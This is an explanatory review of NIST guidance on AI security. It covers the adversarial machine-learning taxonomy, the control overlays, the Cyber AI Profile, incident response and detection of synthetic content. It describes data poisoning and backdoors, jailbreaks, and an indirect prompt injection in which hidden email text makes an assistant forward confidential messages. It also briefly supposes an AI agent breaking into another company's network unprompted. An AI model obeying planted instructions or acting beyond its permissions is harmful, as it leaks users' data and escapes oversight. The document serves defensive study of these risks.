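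Vassilev and colleagues consider three defences promising. In adversarial training, developers add altered inputs with the right labels to the training data, which takes a lot of computation and usually makes the model less accurate on normal inputs. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to an input many times and takes the model's most common answer. This gives a mathematical guarantee against changes up to a certain size, but only for some inputs, and it also reduces accuracy. Formal verification can prove that a model's answer won't change within given limits, but it takes too much computation for large models.

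Many other defences have failed soon after publication. One research team got past ten methods for detecting altered inputs, and another defeated 13 defences. Developers had often tested these defences only against known attacks, so the report recommends testing each defence with attacks designed specifically for it. Researchers still don't know how to build a model that resists evasion without losing accuracy.

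### Poisoning and the supply chain

Poisoning attacks happen during training. Availability poisoning makes a model worse at everything, while targeted poisoning changes its answers on a few chosen inputs. Backdoor poisoning makes the model misbehave only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular pair of sunglasses in a photo of a face. In model poisoning, the attacker changes the model's parameters instead of the training data. This is a particular danger when many participants train one model together, because any of them can submit a malicious update.

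Systems that keep learning from their users are especially vulnerable to attack. Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay in 2016 after users corrupted it in less than a day. Around the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to mislead Gmail's spam filter.

Availability poisoning is usually the easiest to detect, because the model's accuracy drops. To prevent poisoning, developers can remove suspicious training examples, or train several models on separate parts of the data and take a majority vote of their predictions, which limits the influence of poison in any one part. Removing examples works less well when the attacker has poisoned only a small share of the data. For backdoors, developers can also try to reconstruct the trigger, or inspect the trained model and retrain it if they find a backdoor. Most backdoor defences were designed for image classifiers with fixed triggers,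 and may miss triggers that change with the input.

Supply-chain attacks work because few companies build a generative model from scratch. Most download datasets and models from others, and an attacker can supply a bad one. Backdoors in such a model can survive both later training by the customer and safety training. A dataset's publisher can provide cryptographic hashes (digital fingerprints) so that users can check whether the files have changed since it made the hashes. This can't detect poisoning that happened before then.

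Ordinary software scanning can catch some problems in a downloaded model, but finding a backdoor in its parameters requires new methods. Researchers have proposed studying the model's internal workings to find one. Until such methods are reliable, the report's most useful advice is probably to treat every model as an untrusted component and limit the damage its outputs can do.

### Privacy attacks

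Privacy attacks extract information from a model that its owner did not mean to reveal. There are four main ones:

- Data reconstruction recovers the content of training records.
- Membership inference reveals whether a particular record was in the training data. If the data came from patients with a rare disease, this reveals a diagnosis.
- Property inference reveals facts about the training data as a whole, such as the share of people from one ethnic group.
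- Model extraction reveals the model's design or parameters, which can make other attacks easier.

The main defence is differential privacy, which limits how much anyone can learn about one person from a computation. Suppose two datasets, D and D′, differ in one record, and M is a training method that includes some randomness. In the basic definition, for every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × Pr[M(D′) is in S].

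The number ε is the privacy budget. If it is 0, the record makes no difference to the result. If it is 1, the record can make a result at most 2.7 times as likely. A smaller ε gives more privacy but usually a less accurate model, so developers often choose large values. The US Census Bureau used 19.61 for its 2020 release, which under the basic definition means a record could make a result up to about 330 million times as likely. A guarantee that loose is worth very little, although the actual leakage may be much smaller. Vassilev and colleagues therefore recommend also measuring the leakage, for instance by planting artificial records in the training data and checking whether they appear in the model's output.

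Differential privacy protects against reconstruction and membership inference. It does not protect the model itself from extraction, and researchers have reported poor results against property inference. Owners can limit or monitor queries to make extraction harder, but a determined attacker can get around these measures.

Another approach is machine unlearning, which removes a person's data from a trained model on request. Retraining without the data does this exactly. Adjusting the model's parameters takes less computation but gives a weaker guarantee that the data has been removed.

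### Prompt injection and misuse

In a direct prompting attack, the attacker is the system's user. The attack is called direct prompt injection if the system adds the user's instructions to more trusted ones, such as the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt). A jailbreak is an attack that gets a system to produce output its developer has restricted. The usual goal of direct prompting attacks is misuse, but a user may also want to extract the system prompt or other confidential information.

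In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a document or web page that the system later reads while working for someone else. The attacker doesn't need to use the system at all. The attack works because language models receive instructions and data through the same channel and can treat data as instructions. A similar flaw has allowed attacks on databases for decades.

Developers try to prevent misuse by training models to refuse harmful requests and by putting rules in the system prompt. An attacker who can modify the model may be able to remove its refusals by training it further. This is especially a problem when anyone can download the model's parameters. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) lists other guardrails, including filters on prompts and outputs, approval steps before the system acts, and continuous monitoring.

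Filters have trouble identifying harmful requests because language is ambiguous. Vassilev's example is "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks", which could be a question about history, a student's question about cryptography or a request for help with a crime. Allowing it may help a criminal, but blocking it will annoy the student. Attackers can also hide a harmful request in a story or role-play, or build up to it over several messages.

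Cryptographers can often prove that a method is secure under stated conditions, but nobody has such proofs for the widely used machine-learning algorithms against any of these classes of attack. People adopt most defences because they seem to work, and a new attack may show that they don't.

### An example: the email assistant

Suppose a company gives its staff an AI assistant that can read and forward their email. An outsider sends an employee an email with hidden text instructing the assistant to forward confidential messages to an outside address. When the employee asks for a summary of the day's email, the assistant reads the hidden text and forwards the messages.

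| Dimension | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Type of system | Generative, and an agent | It writes text and takes actions |
| Stage | Deployment | The model is already trained and in use |
| Goal | Privacy (NISTAML.03) | The attacker wants confidential messages |
| Capability | Resource control | The attacker can put text where the assistant will read it |
| Knowledge | Black-box | The attacker needs to know only that the company probably uses such an assistant |
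| Class of attack | Indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015) | The instructions come from a third party, not the user |

If the hidden text told the assistant to misreport an invoice, the goal would be integrity, and if it made the assistant stop working, availability, but the class and its number would stay the same. If the employee typed the instructions to get round the company's restrictions, the attack would be direct prompt injection (NISTAML.018). An attacker who had obtained the system prompt would count as grey-box.

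The classification helps the company avoid spending money on the wrong defence. Cleaning the training data would not stop the attack, because the attacker never touched that data. Differential privacy would not help either, because it protects training records and the messages are in the mailbox. The company should instead focus on what the assistant reads and what it may do, for example by requiring the employee's approval before it sends anything outside the company. NIST covers such controls in its cybersecurity publications. The classification does not show how often the attack would succeed, so the company would need to test that.

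### Three editions

NIST's work on the taxonomy goes back to a draft from October 2019. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Oprea and Vassilev, 2023) replaced it with a new draft, and NIST has since issued two final editions and a draft of a third.

| Date | Number | Status | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | AI 100-2e2023 | Replaced | First final edition; covers predictive and generative AI |
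| March 2025 | AI 100-2e2025 | Final | Numbered index; restructured section on generative AI; updated material on prompt injection, agents, supply chains and benchmarks |
| 9 November 2026 | SP 2400-102e2026 ipd | Initial public draft | Focus on agents; separate index of attacks on them |

The first edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2024) has 2023 in its report number, although NIST approved it on 2 January 2024. According to SecurityWeek, the report's main warning was that there is "no silver bullet" against these attacks.

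The index was the most practical addition in 2025, because it lets a contract or test report refer to one class of attack instead of a whole chapter. In a presentation on that edition, Vassilev said he hoped companies would use the index to build products that check compliance. Such a product could show that a supplier had considered NISTAML.015, but not that the supplier's defence works.

The 2025 index has no separate heading for agents, so the email assistant has to go under generative AI. A draft by Hamin and four colleagues, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), would change this. NIST (2026) says it focuses on attacks on "agentic SI systems" and defences against them, with a new index for these attacks alongside the general one. Anyone can comment on the draft until 18 December 2026. Until NIST publishes a final version, contracts should cite the March 2025 edition.

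### The argument from Gödel

In June 2026 NIST announced a mathematical proof by Vassilev that, in NIST's view, supports monitoring and updating AI systems continuously instead of securing them once. The journal version, *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2026), had appeared in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May.

Vassilev adapted a result by the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true mathematical statement. Vassilev used a later version by Gregory Chaitin, which concerns the length of computer programs.

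The argument has three main premises. The first is that everything an AI system does is computation. The second is that the system's guardrails are a finite set of rules that work as a "checker", a program that accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a proof the checker can verify. The third is that a policy forbids infinitely many prompts, because anyone can make a forbidden prompt longer by adding harmless words.

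The proof then goes as follows:

1. Choose a large number n, and consider the statement "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n bits".
2. There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, the statement must be true of some of them.
3. Write a program that searches through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepts a proof of the statement for some x. The program then outputs that x.
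4. This program is short. Only the number n in it changes, and writing n takes about log<sub>2</sub> n bits, or 20 bits if n is a million. For a large enough n, the whole program is therefore shorter than n bits.
5. If the search ever succeeded, a program shorter than n bits would have output x, although the checker had just accepted a proof that no such program exists. The search therefore never succeeds, and the checker cannot verify the statement for any prompt, even where it is true.

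Vassilev concludes that some prompts will get past any policy. NIST says in its announcement that there will always be a way to make an AI system disregard its rules, and that it is "just a matter of finding it".

This conclusion does not follow from the proof. The checker cannot verify a statement about how short a program can produce a prompt, which is unrelated to whether the prompt is harmful or whether a filter would stop it. Vassilev also defines the forbidden prompts as ones that the policy blocks, so the prompts in the proof are not ones that got through. The theorem would still apply to the checker if the filter blocked every prompt, even though nobody could then jailbreak the system.

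Such a filter would be useless. The proof does not settle the practical question of whether a system can stop every harmful prompt and still answer the harmless ones.

Vassilev also gives a version for real systems, which accept only prompts of limited length. The number of possible prompts is then finite, but there are far too many to test. In one of this version's two cases, the statement about program length is false for every forbidden prompt. The checker then rejects the statement because it is false, which does not indicate a weakness.

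The proof also does not show how many dangerous prompts exist, how hard they are to find or how often attacks succeed. Vassilev points out that it gives attackers no method to follow. A more general version of the proof implies that there are truths no AI system can prove, but Vassilev says this would not stop AI from making new scientific discoveries.

NIST advises organisations to keep red teams searching for new attacks, update their guardrails whenever the teams find one, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make new attacks too expensive for attackers.

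This is sensible advice, but the long record of broken defences supports it better than the theorem does. An updated set of guardrails is still finite, so the theorem still applies. The case for updating depends on whether defenders can find weaknesses faster and with fewer resources than attackers can, which has to be tested by experiment. In the paper, Vassilev claims only that updating a policy to cover newly discovered prompts "may be effective".

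## Securing AI systems with NIST's cybersecurity publications

NIST's taxonomy helps a company work out which attacks to prepare for. The company's security staff still have to choose safeguards, put them in place and show an assessor that they work. NIST is adapting three of its general cybersecurity publications to help staff do this for AI systems.

SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security and privacy controls. A control is a safeguard such as AC-06, "least privilege", which gives each user only the access their work requires. SP 800-53B sorts the controls into baselines for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems, and SP 800-53A explains how to assess the controls. Federal agencies must apply these controls to most of their systems. Companies can choose whether to use them, unless a contract requires it.

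The Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 (CSF) is voluntary and more general. It lists 106 outcomes that a security programme should achieve, under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. An organisation decides how to achieve each outcome, often by using controls from SP 800-53.

SP 800-218 is for people who produce software. It covers preparing staff and tools, protecting code, finding flaws before release and dealing with flaws that turn up later.

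| If you want to | Use | Based on | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develop or fine-tune a generative model | SP 800-218A | SP 800-218 | Final since July 2024 |
| Choose controls for a particular AI system | Control overlays (IR 8605 series) | SP 800-53 | Outline of one overlay, January 2026 |
| Review a whole security programme | Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) | CSF 2.0 | Preliminary draft, December 2025 |
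| Respond to a cyberattack | SP 800-61r3 | CSF 2.0 | Final since April 2025; AI update planned |

SP 800-218A is the only finished document in the table that NIST wrote specifically for AI.

### SP 800-218A: developing generative models

SP 800-218A adapts SP 800-218 to generative AI and dual-use foundation models. It is for companies that produce models, companies that build them into products, and buyers who want to know what to ask a supplier. It covers collecting data, training, fine-tuning and evaluating a model, and integrating it into other software, but not running the finished system.

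SP 800-218A keeps the tasks in SP 800-218, gives each a priority and adds advice specific to AI. It also adds new tasks, because a model depends on its data and parameters as well as its code. It recommends that developers protect training data and model weights from unauthorised access and changes, and continuously monitor the environment where they build the model.

The largest addition is practice PW.3, on checking data before use. For example, an insurer fine-tuning a language model on old letters to customers would check the letters for signs of poisoning and tampering. It would also record where the letters came from, noting any it could not trace, and include adversarial examples in its training and test data.

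SP 800-218A is still in use. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026) listed it among the agency's AI security projects in April. But the White House budget office has dropped its general requirement for software suppliers to follow SP 800-218, so a supplier usually has to follow either document only if a customer requires it.

If it has the resources, NIST proposes to create a table matching the controls in its SP 800-53 catalogue to the practices in SP 800-218A and AI 800-1, the draft guideline on misuse (NIST, 2025). The table would help developers that already report on SP 800-53 controls avoid documenting the same work twice.

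### Control overlays: adapting the catalogue

A control overlay is a selection of controls adapted to one kind of system. NIST announced its overlays for AI in August 2025 under the name Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). It renamed the project Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS) on 20 October 2026.

The project has five use cases, which NIST plans to cover in four volumes after a general introduction:

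| Document | Subject | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| IR 8605 | Overview and method | Included in the January 2026 outline |
| IR 8605A | Using and fine-tuning predictive AI | Included in the January 2026 outline |
| IR 8605B | Adapting and using generative AI, such as an assistant | Planned |
| IR 8605C | Controls for AI developers | Planned |
| IR 8605D | Using agents, with one use case for a single agent and one for several | Planned |

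The timetable has slipped repeatedly. NIST first aimed to issue a public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In January it moved the target to between April and June 2026. In May, Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026) reported that the predictive overlay was due that summer and the agent overlay in late summer or early autumn. In early December, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still contained only the January outline. NIST has said it will finalise the whole series in 2027 if it has the resources.

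The outline, which NIST (2026) issued for a workshop, shows how the overlays will work. NIST starts with a use case and matches the attacks in its taxonomy to controls. It then identifies the controls that an organisation should already have and adapts the selected controls to the use case. The entry for each control lists the relevant stages of the AI life cycle, any assumptions, NIST's changes and the numbers that identify the attacks the control addresses.

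NIST worked out 11 controls in this way and listed 48 more as candidates. It kept the wording of all 11 requirements, added an explanation to each, and suggested how often to carry out one of them. Five of the 11 are in the moderate baseline, so many organisations will already have them and will only need to extend them to AI.

The overlay looks less demanding than it is because NIST assumes that the organisation has already put in place the whole moderate baseline, which contains nearly 300 controls and enhancements (additions to a control). A small company without a security programme would have to put most of these in place first. NIST asked reviewers to suggest other starting points and said it would revisit the assumption.

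The attack numbers also need checking. NIST's explanation of SI-04(02), on automated monitoring, mentions poisoning and evasion, but the entry's only attack number is from the taxonomy's privacy group. A company that chose controls by searching for poisoning attack numbers would miss SI-04(02).

### Example: a model that predicts freezer failures

Suppose a company that maintains supermarket freezers buys a predictive model and runs it on its own servers. Every month it fine-tunes the model on sensor readings and repair records, and it uses the predictions to schedule repairs.

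The company picks the overlay outline for predictive AI. Its system fits the first of the outline's two use cases, which is predicting equipment failures from an organisation's own data. The other is screening job applications from the public.

The company then checks that its system has a moderate impact, meaning that a security failure could do serious harm but not severe or catastrophic harm. Spoiled food would probably count as serious harm. If the freezers held vaccines that patients urgently needed, the company might have to start from the high baseline instead.

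**Selecting and adapting controls.** The company's main worry is data poisoning (NISTAML.013 in the taxonomy), in which someone falsifies repair records so that the model learns to ignore failing compressors. It also worries about flaws in its machine-learning software and about releasing a bad monthly update. It selects three controls:

| Control | What NIST adds for predictive AI | The company's version | Evidence |
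|---|---|---|---|
| AC-06, least privilege | Cover software services, models and data pipelines as well as people | The training software can read repair records but cannot change them | List of permissions; access logs; result of an attempt to change a record |
| RA-05, vulnerability scanning | Scan at deployment, after significant changes to the model or pipeline, and at intervals based on risk | Scan before every monthly release and once a week in between | Dated scan reports; records of repairs |
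| SA-15(01), quality metrics | Do not deploy a model that misses the organisation's own targets | Each version must predict 90 percent of failures in 500 past cases, and at least 85 percent after engineers falsify 1 percent of the training records | Written targets; results for every version; decisions to reject a version |

The first two controls are in the moderate baseline, so the company extends what it already does. It has to add SA-15(01), which is outside that baseline. The company chose the percentages, since NIST lets each organisation set its own targets.

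NIST says assessors can use the existing procedures in SP 800-53A, whose three methods are examining records, interviewing staff and testing. For AC-06, the assessor might read the list of permissions, ask an engineer which people can change them, and then try to alter a repair record from the training software's account. If the attempt succeeds, the control has failed, even if the written policy is correct.

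The company's entry might then read: "We tested AC-06 for the freezer model on 3 March. Staff accounts were correct, but the training account can still edit repair records. The database team will remove this permission by 14 March and retest. The relevant attack is NISTAML.013." This entry is more useful to the assessor than a statement that the company "follows NIST guidance", because somebody else can repeat the test.

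The three controls leave some gaps. A technician who is allowed to enter repair records can still enter false ones, so the company should also compare the records with the sensor readings. Vulnerability scans will probably miss a backdoor in the model. The assessor can confirm that the safeguards work as described, but this does not prove that the model has not been poisoned.

The company should also describe its source as "NIST annotated outline, January 2026". It cannot truthfully claim to comply with a NIST overlay for AI, because NIST has not yet published one.

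### The Cyber AI Profile

The overlays are for particular systems, while the Cyber AI Profile is for an organisation's whole security programme. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, go through all 106 CSF outcomes and note where AI changes what an organisation should do. They divide the subject into three focus areas:

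- **Secure** covers protecting the organisation's own AI systems, including their data and suppliers.
- **Defend** covers using AI for security work, such as sorting through alerts, and the risks of doing so.
- **Thwart** covers resisting attackers who use AI, for instance to write convincing emails or run an attack with little human help.

A company that uses no AI can skip much of the first two but still needs the third. For example, the freezer company's accounts staff could receive a fake video call from their chief executive even if the company has no model.

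The draft gives each outcome a priority from 1 (high) to 3 (foundational) in each focus area. For example, outcome PR.AA-01 is that the organisation manages the identities and credentials of its users, services and hardware. It has priority 1 under Secure, because AI systems may need their own accounts so that staff can trace the systems' actions. It has priority 2 under Defend, where the draft suggests using AI to spot unusual logins. It has priority 1 under Thwart, because AI makes it easier for attackers to steal credentials.

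Readers objected that the method behind the priorities was unclear and that giving one outcome several priorities was confusing. Megas and colleagues had acknowledged that setting priorities was subjective. In April 2026 NIST presented four options and said it preferred to remove the priorities. It argued that the priorities would soon be out of date and that organisations could set their own from the explanations in the profile. Removing them would keep the profile current for longer, but a small firm would lose its main guide to what to do first.

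Readers also found the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply" ambiguous, and some organisations already define their standard practices differently. The draft uses the phrase wherever it has nothing specific to AI to add. NIST proposed to explain that the phrase means it found no considerations specific to AI and that the existing security programme is sufficient, within the organisation's acceptable level of risk. This is clearer, but "sufficient" is a strong word when the only evidence is that nobody has identified a special problem.

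A third complaint was that the draft paid too little attention to agents. At a session in May, NIST discussed adding a separate section on them, covering them under every outcome, or revising only the outcomes agents affect most. It also said it would draw on more than 500 responses to CAISI's request for information on agent security for the agent overlay.

The document's number, IR 8596 iprd, marks it as an initial preliminary draft, the stage before the usual initial public draft. Comments closed on 30 January 2026. NIST planned to release the next version in 2026, and in May an official expected it that summer. In mid-November, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, which uses the project's new name, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments". Organisations can use the draft to look for gaps in their programmes, but they should not base a scoring system on priorities that NIST wants to drop.

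### Responding to AI incidents

NIST finalised its current guideline on responding to cyberattacks, SP 800-61r3, in April 2025. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) traces the guideline back to a 1991 publication. Earlier editions helped organisations set up a response team. The current one follows the CSF and treats incident response as part of the whole security programme.

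NIST held a workshop on 14 May 2026 as part of its work on AI incidents under the AI Action Plan. At the workshop, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) proposed two categories of incident.

An AI cybersecurity incident is an attack that compromises, or threatens to compromise, an AI system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, such as poisoning its data or stealing the model. In an AI-induced incident, the development, use or malfunction of an AI system causes harm in some other way. Examples include criminals using a model to help build a weapon, a chatbot encouraging a user's delusions, and an AI system failing in critical infrastructure.

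The freezer company can follow SP 800-61r3 if a rival poisons its repair records, because that is a cybersecurity incident. The guideline is much less help if the model misses failures during an unusually hot summer, since nobody has attacked it. NIST may not cover that kind of failure either, because Raunak and Cihon suggested concentrating on harm to national security and public safety.

The categories can also overlap. If an AI agent breaks into another company's network without being told to, the incident is an AI malfunction for the agent's developer and an ordinary cyberattack for the other company. Both need to preserve evidence and exchange information, but neither may know at first that an agent was responsible.

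Nelson raised related questions for the next edition of SP 800-61. AI can be the target of an attack, a means of deceiving people, or a tool that helps attackers or defenders work faster. The current edition does not assume that defenders use AI. He asked which real incidents justify new guidance and what to tell response teams when only the attacker uses AI. He also noted a possible overlap with the Thwart part of the Cyber AI Profile.

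More than 400 people took part in the workshop, and NIST announced its report, IR 8621, on 2 November 2026. The areas for future work in NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) include updating SP 800-61, finding ways to help model developers prepare, collecting evidence, sharing information about incidents, and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. IR 8621 reports the participants' views and NIST's findings, so response teams should keep using SP 800-61r3 until NIST revises it.

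NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for handling incidents that occur while companies train and evaluate AI agents.

### Too many documents, and controls written for other software

A company that fine-tunes a language model and runs it as an agent might eventually need SP 800-53 and its two companions, SP 800-218A, several overlays, the Cyber AI Profile, the attack taxonomy and SP 800-61. Some of the advice overlaps, such as the recommendation in both the overlay outline and the profile to give AI systems their own identities.

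NIST says organisations can add the AI guidance to what they already do. Victoria Pillitteri, who manages the NIST group responsible for the overlays, told a conference in May that "it's not a rip and replace", as Washington Technology reported. NIST also says organisations can use as many or as few of the overlays' suggestions as they need. In October, NIST (2026) issued a draft handbook for executives, SP 800-100r1, that outlines how its main frameworks relate to one another. The handbook may help managers find the right document, but their staff will still have to read the same number of documents.

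The more serious objection is that NIST wrote its controls for conventional software. Megas and colleagues acknowledge that AI systems behave less predictably, that their weaknesses are harder to find, and that some are inherent in the model or its data. NIST replies that the controls for AI will be "largely similar" to those for any software, and that SP 800-53 is flexible enough to handle the differences.

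NIST is probably right about access, configuration and logging, because an AI system runs on ordinary computers and attackers often use ordinary methods. Its case is weaker for attacks on the model itself. The predictive outline suggests checking incoming data for commands, much as developers do to protect databases. This can work for sensor readings, which have a fixed format, but it will work less well for a language model, which has to accept ordinary sentences.

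NIST's method includes a step for finding risks that existing controls do not cover, and the agency has invited proposals for controls that are not in SP 800-53. But none of the 59 controls in the January outline is new. The overlays for generative AI and AI agents will be a harder test of whether the SP 800-53 catalogue is enough.

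## Labelling and detecting AI-generated content

NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (NIST AI 100-4, 2024) reviews techniques that could help, for example, a newspaper tell whether a photo from a stranger came from a camera or an AI system. It covers images, video, audio and text that AI has generated or significantly altered. The report is one of those requested in Executive Order 14110.

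NIST does not recommend any technique or product. Researchers had not fully examined how well many of the techniques work, and the value of each depends on who uses it and for what. NIST's analysis still supports some choices:

| If you want to | Consider | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Show where your own photos or videos came from | Signed metadata | Someone with the signing key vouched for the file's recorded history |
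| Mark what your AI system produces | A hidden watermark, with signed metadata for extra detail | The content probably came from your system |
| Check material from an unknown source | A detector, with an expert to review what it flags | The content resembles known AI output |
| Stop known abuse images from spreading | Hash matching | The file matches one that somebody has already reported or classified |

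For high-risk uses, such as election security, NIST suggests combining several techniques.

### Provenance metadata

Metadata is information stored with a file, such as when someone made it and with what tool. Anyone who can edit the file can usually change its metadata, so a more secure method adds a digital signature. The camera or editing program computes a short fingerprint (a hash) of the content and metadata, and signs it with a secret key. The recipient's software checks the signature with the matching public key, and checks that a trusted certificate authority has confirmed who owns the key. The check fails if anyone has altered the content or metadata since the signing. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes a free specification for signing images, audio and video this way.

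A valid signature proves that the holder of the key signed this content with this metadata, but the metadata can still be wrong. For example, a camera may sign a picture that its own AI software has already altered. A thief who extracts a camera's key can also use it to sign fakes.

Metadata most often fails as a label because it gets lost. Social media platforms often strip it from uploaded files, sometimes to protect users' privacy, so its absence is weak evidence that a picture is fake. Plain text loses its metadata when someone copies it into another document. A publisher can keep a second copy of the metadata in an online repository, but such repositories were not yet widespread in 2024.

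Labels can also backfire. In one experiment that NIST cites, people trusted honest media less when a label said the provenance information was incomplete or falsified than when there was no label. NIST found little agreement on how to design labels, so a publisher should test them on readers first.

### Watermarks

A watermark is part of the content itself. It may be visible, like the logo across a stock photo, or hidden so that only software can find it.

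One method for labelling text works on tokens, the words or parts of words that language models generate. At each step, the software uses the preceding tokens to sort the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, and the model chooses green tokens more often. The detector recreates the lists and counts the green tokens. If half the vocabulary is green at each step, 200 tokens of ordinary text should contain about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of about 7. A count of 130 would happen by chance in fewer than one text in 10,000.

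A count that high is strong evidence that the text came from a model with that watermark. A low count proves little, because many tools add no watermark and people who run a model themselves can usually switch the watermark off.

The method also needs some freedom in the choice of words. A model has only one sensible way to continue "1 + 1 =", so it cannot hide anything there. Paraphrasing is a bigger problem. Researchers cut the detection rate for texts of about 225 words to 20 percent by repeatedly paraphrasing them with another model. In more practical tests, paraphrasing only slightly affected detection in texts of more than about 400 words.

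Image watermarks have a similar weakness. Researchers proved that an attacker can remove any watermark that changes the pixels only slightly, by adding noise to the image and then removing the noise. Watermarks that developers build into the generation process may be harder to remove, but researchers have removed some of them too.

Attackers can also forge watermarks. In one study, detectors attributed 80 percent of an attacker's texts to a model that had not written them. Keeping the detector private makes forgery harder, but then outsiders have to rely on the company that runs it.

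### Detectors and their errors

Other detectors look for traces that AI leaves behind, such as mismatched reflections, unusual pixel patterns or unusually predictable wording. They can work on unmarked content, but they often do much worse on content from generators that were not in their training data. In a 2023 study, detectors correctly classified 61 to 70 percent of images from unfamiliar generators, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. Text detectors do little better than chance on short passages, and they flag English text as AI-generated more often when the writer is not a native speaker.

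Two error rates describe a detector:

- The **false-positive rate** is the share of human-made items that it wrongly flags as synthetic.
- The **false-negative rate** is the share of synthetic items that it misses.

Most detectors give each item a score and flag those above a threshold the user sets. Raising this threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

Neither rate shows what share of flagged items are synthetic, because that also depends on how common synthetic items are. Suppose readers send a newspaper 10,000 photos, of which 100 are synthetic. Its detector has a false-positive rate of 2 percent and a false-negative rate of 10 percent.

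| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Real | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 288 flagged photos are synthetic, so 69 percent of the alarms are false. If half of the 10,000 photos were synthetic, the same detector would flag 4,500 synthetic photos and 100 real ones, and only 2 percent of its alarms would be false. In general, if p is the share of items that are synthetic,

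share of flagged items that are synthetic = p × (1 − false-negative rate) ÷ [p × (1 − false-negative rate) + (1 − p) × false-positive rate].

Accuracy, the share of all items a detector gets right, does not reveal the problem. The newspaper's detector is 97.9 percent accurate, but a program that never flagged anything would be 99 percent accurate.

The newspaper can still use the detector to choose 288 photos for an editor to examine. It should not reject a photo or accuse the sender because of the flag alone. NIST notes that schools have wrongly accused students of cheating because of text detector results. Where a false alarm could do serious damage, a buyer should ask what share of synthetic items the detector catches when its false-positive rate is very low, such as 0.01 percent.

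### The GenAI pilot

NIST has run a contest between generators and detectors. *2024 NIST GenAI (Pilot Study)* (Iyer, Seo and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of its first round on text, which began in April 2024. Of the 172 entities that registered, 14 organisations took part, with six generator teams and 11 detector teams.

Each generator had to summarise about 25 news articles in no more than 250 words. The detectors received a mix of AI and human summaries, but not the articles, and scored each summary from 0 (human) to 1 (AI). NIST generated the first AI summaries with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and added the teams' summaries in later rounds.

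| Detector round | AI summaries | Human summaries | Outside detector teams | Submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 40 | 11 | 50 |
| 2 | 430 | 100 | 8 | 137 |
| 3 | 1,503 | 180 | 6 | 161, including one from NIST |

The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen AI-written text a higher score than a randomly chosen human-written one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In the first round, AUCs ranged from about 0.4 to 1.

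By the third round, one detector had an AUC above 0.996 against 26 sets of AI summaries, including GPT-4's. At the other extreme, one pairing of detector and generator produced an AUC of 0.008, which means the detector nearly always rated the human summaries as more likely to be AI-generated than the AI summaries.

The results for another detector, submission 397, are the most instructive. It caught essentially every summary in seven sets from one generator team, but missed every summary in four other sets, two of them from the same team. Its scores imply that it wrongly flagged just one of the 180 human summaries. Its false-positive rate was therefore under 1 percent, while its false-negative rate was about 0 or 100 percent depending on the generator. Someone who doesn't know where a text came from can't know which of those applies. (Anyone checking these figures should know that the published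 table of the strongest detectors has its two columns of submission numbers the wrong way round.)

Iyer and colleagues conclude that detectors generally improved, because a larger share of the later submissions had an AUC near 1. This is weak evidence of progress because the test sets changed, five of the 11 teams dropped out, and one team's share of the submissions rose from 8 of 50 to 92 of 161. The pilot also covered only news summaries written entirely by a person or entirely by AI, and NIST's own generators are now far behind the best models.

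### Later rounds and newer research

NIST planned a pilot on images for 2025 and has redesigned the text contest. The *2025 NIST GenAI Text Challenge Evaluation Plan* (Seo, Iyer and Lee, 2025) added a third kind of team, "prompters", who write instructions that lead a model to produce either accurate text or text that is misleading but persuasive. Detectors must now also predict what share of the public would believe a text. According to NIST's *GenAI* page on the 2026 text challenge, the misleading texts can be used to train detectors. NIST scheduled a dry run for September and October 2026 but had set no dates for the main phases.

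In October 2026, NIST also listed a challenge on image watermarks as under way and challenges on images and audio as still to come. It listed no results after the text pilot.

AI 100-4 has had some influence on this programme, since Iyer and colleagues use its three categories of detection: looking for watermarks or metadata, analysing the content automatically, and getting help from people.

Most of the accuracy figures in AI 100-4 come from studies published between 2022 and 2024, so they are a poor guide to how well current products work. The underlying weaknesses persist, however. MediaEval's *Synthetic Images*, a 2026 research competition, still lists new generators and recompressed images as obstacles to detection. In PAN's *Text Watermarking*, another 2026 competition, teams add watermarks to political speeches, the organisers attack the texts, and the teams try to detect the watermarks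 again. JPEG Trust runs a similar benchmark for images, using watermarks that carry 100 bits of data. Researchers evidently do not consider durability a solved problem, and buyers should ask for recent tests on the generators and edits they expect to encounter.

### Sexual abuse material and intimate images

NIST deals separately with AI-generated child sexual abuse material and with intimate images of real people made without their consent. A label helps less here, because the images harm the people they depict even when everyone knows they are fake. An offender could also falsely label a real image of abuse as AI-generated, which might lead investigators to overlook the victim.

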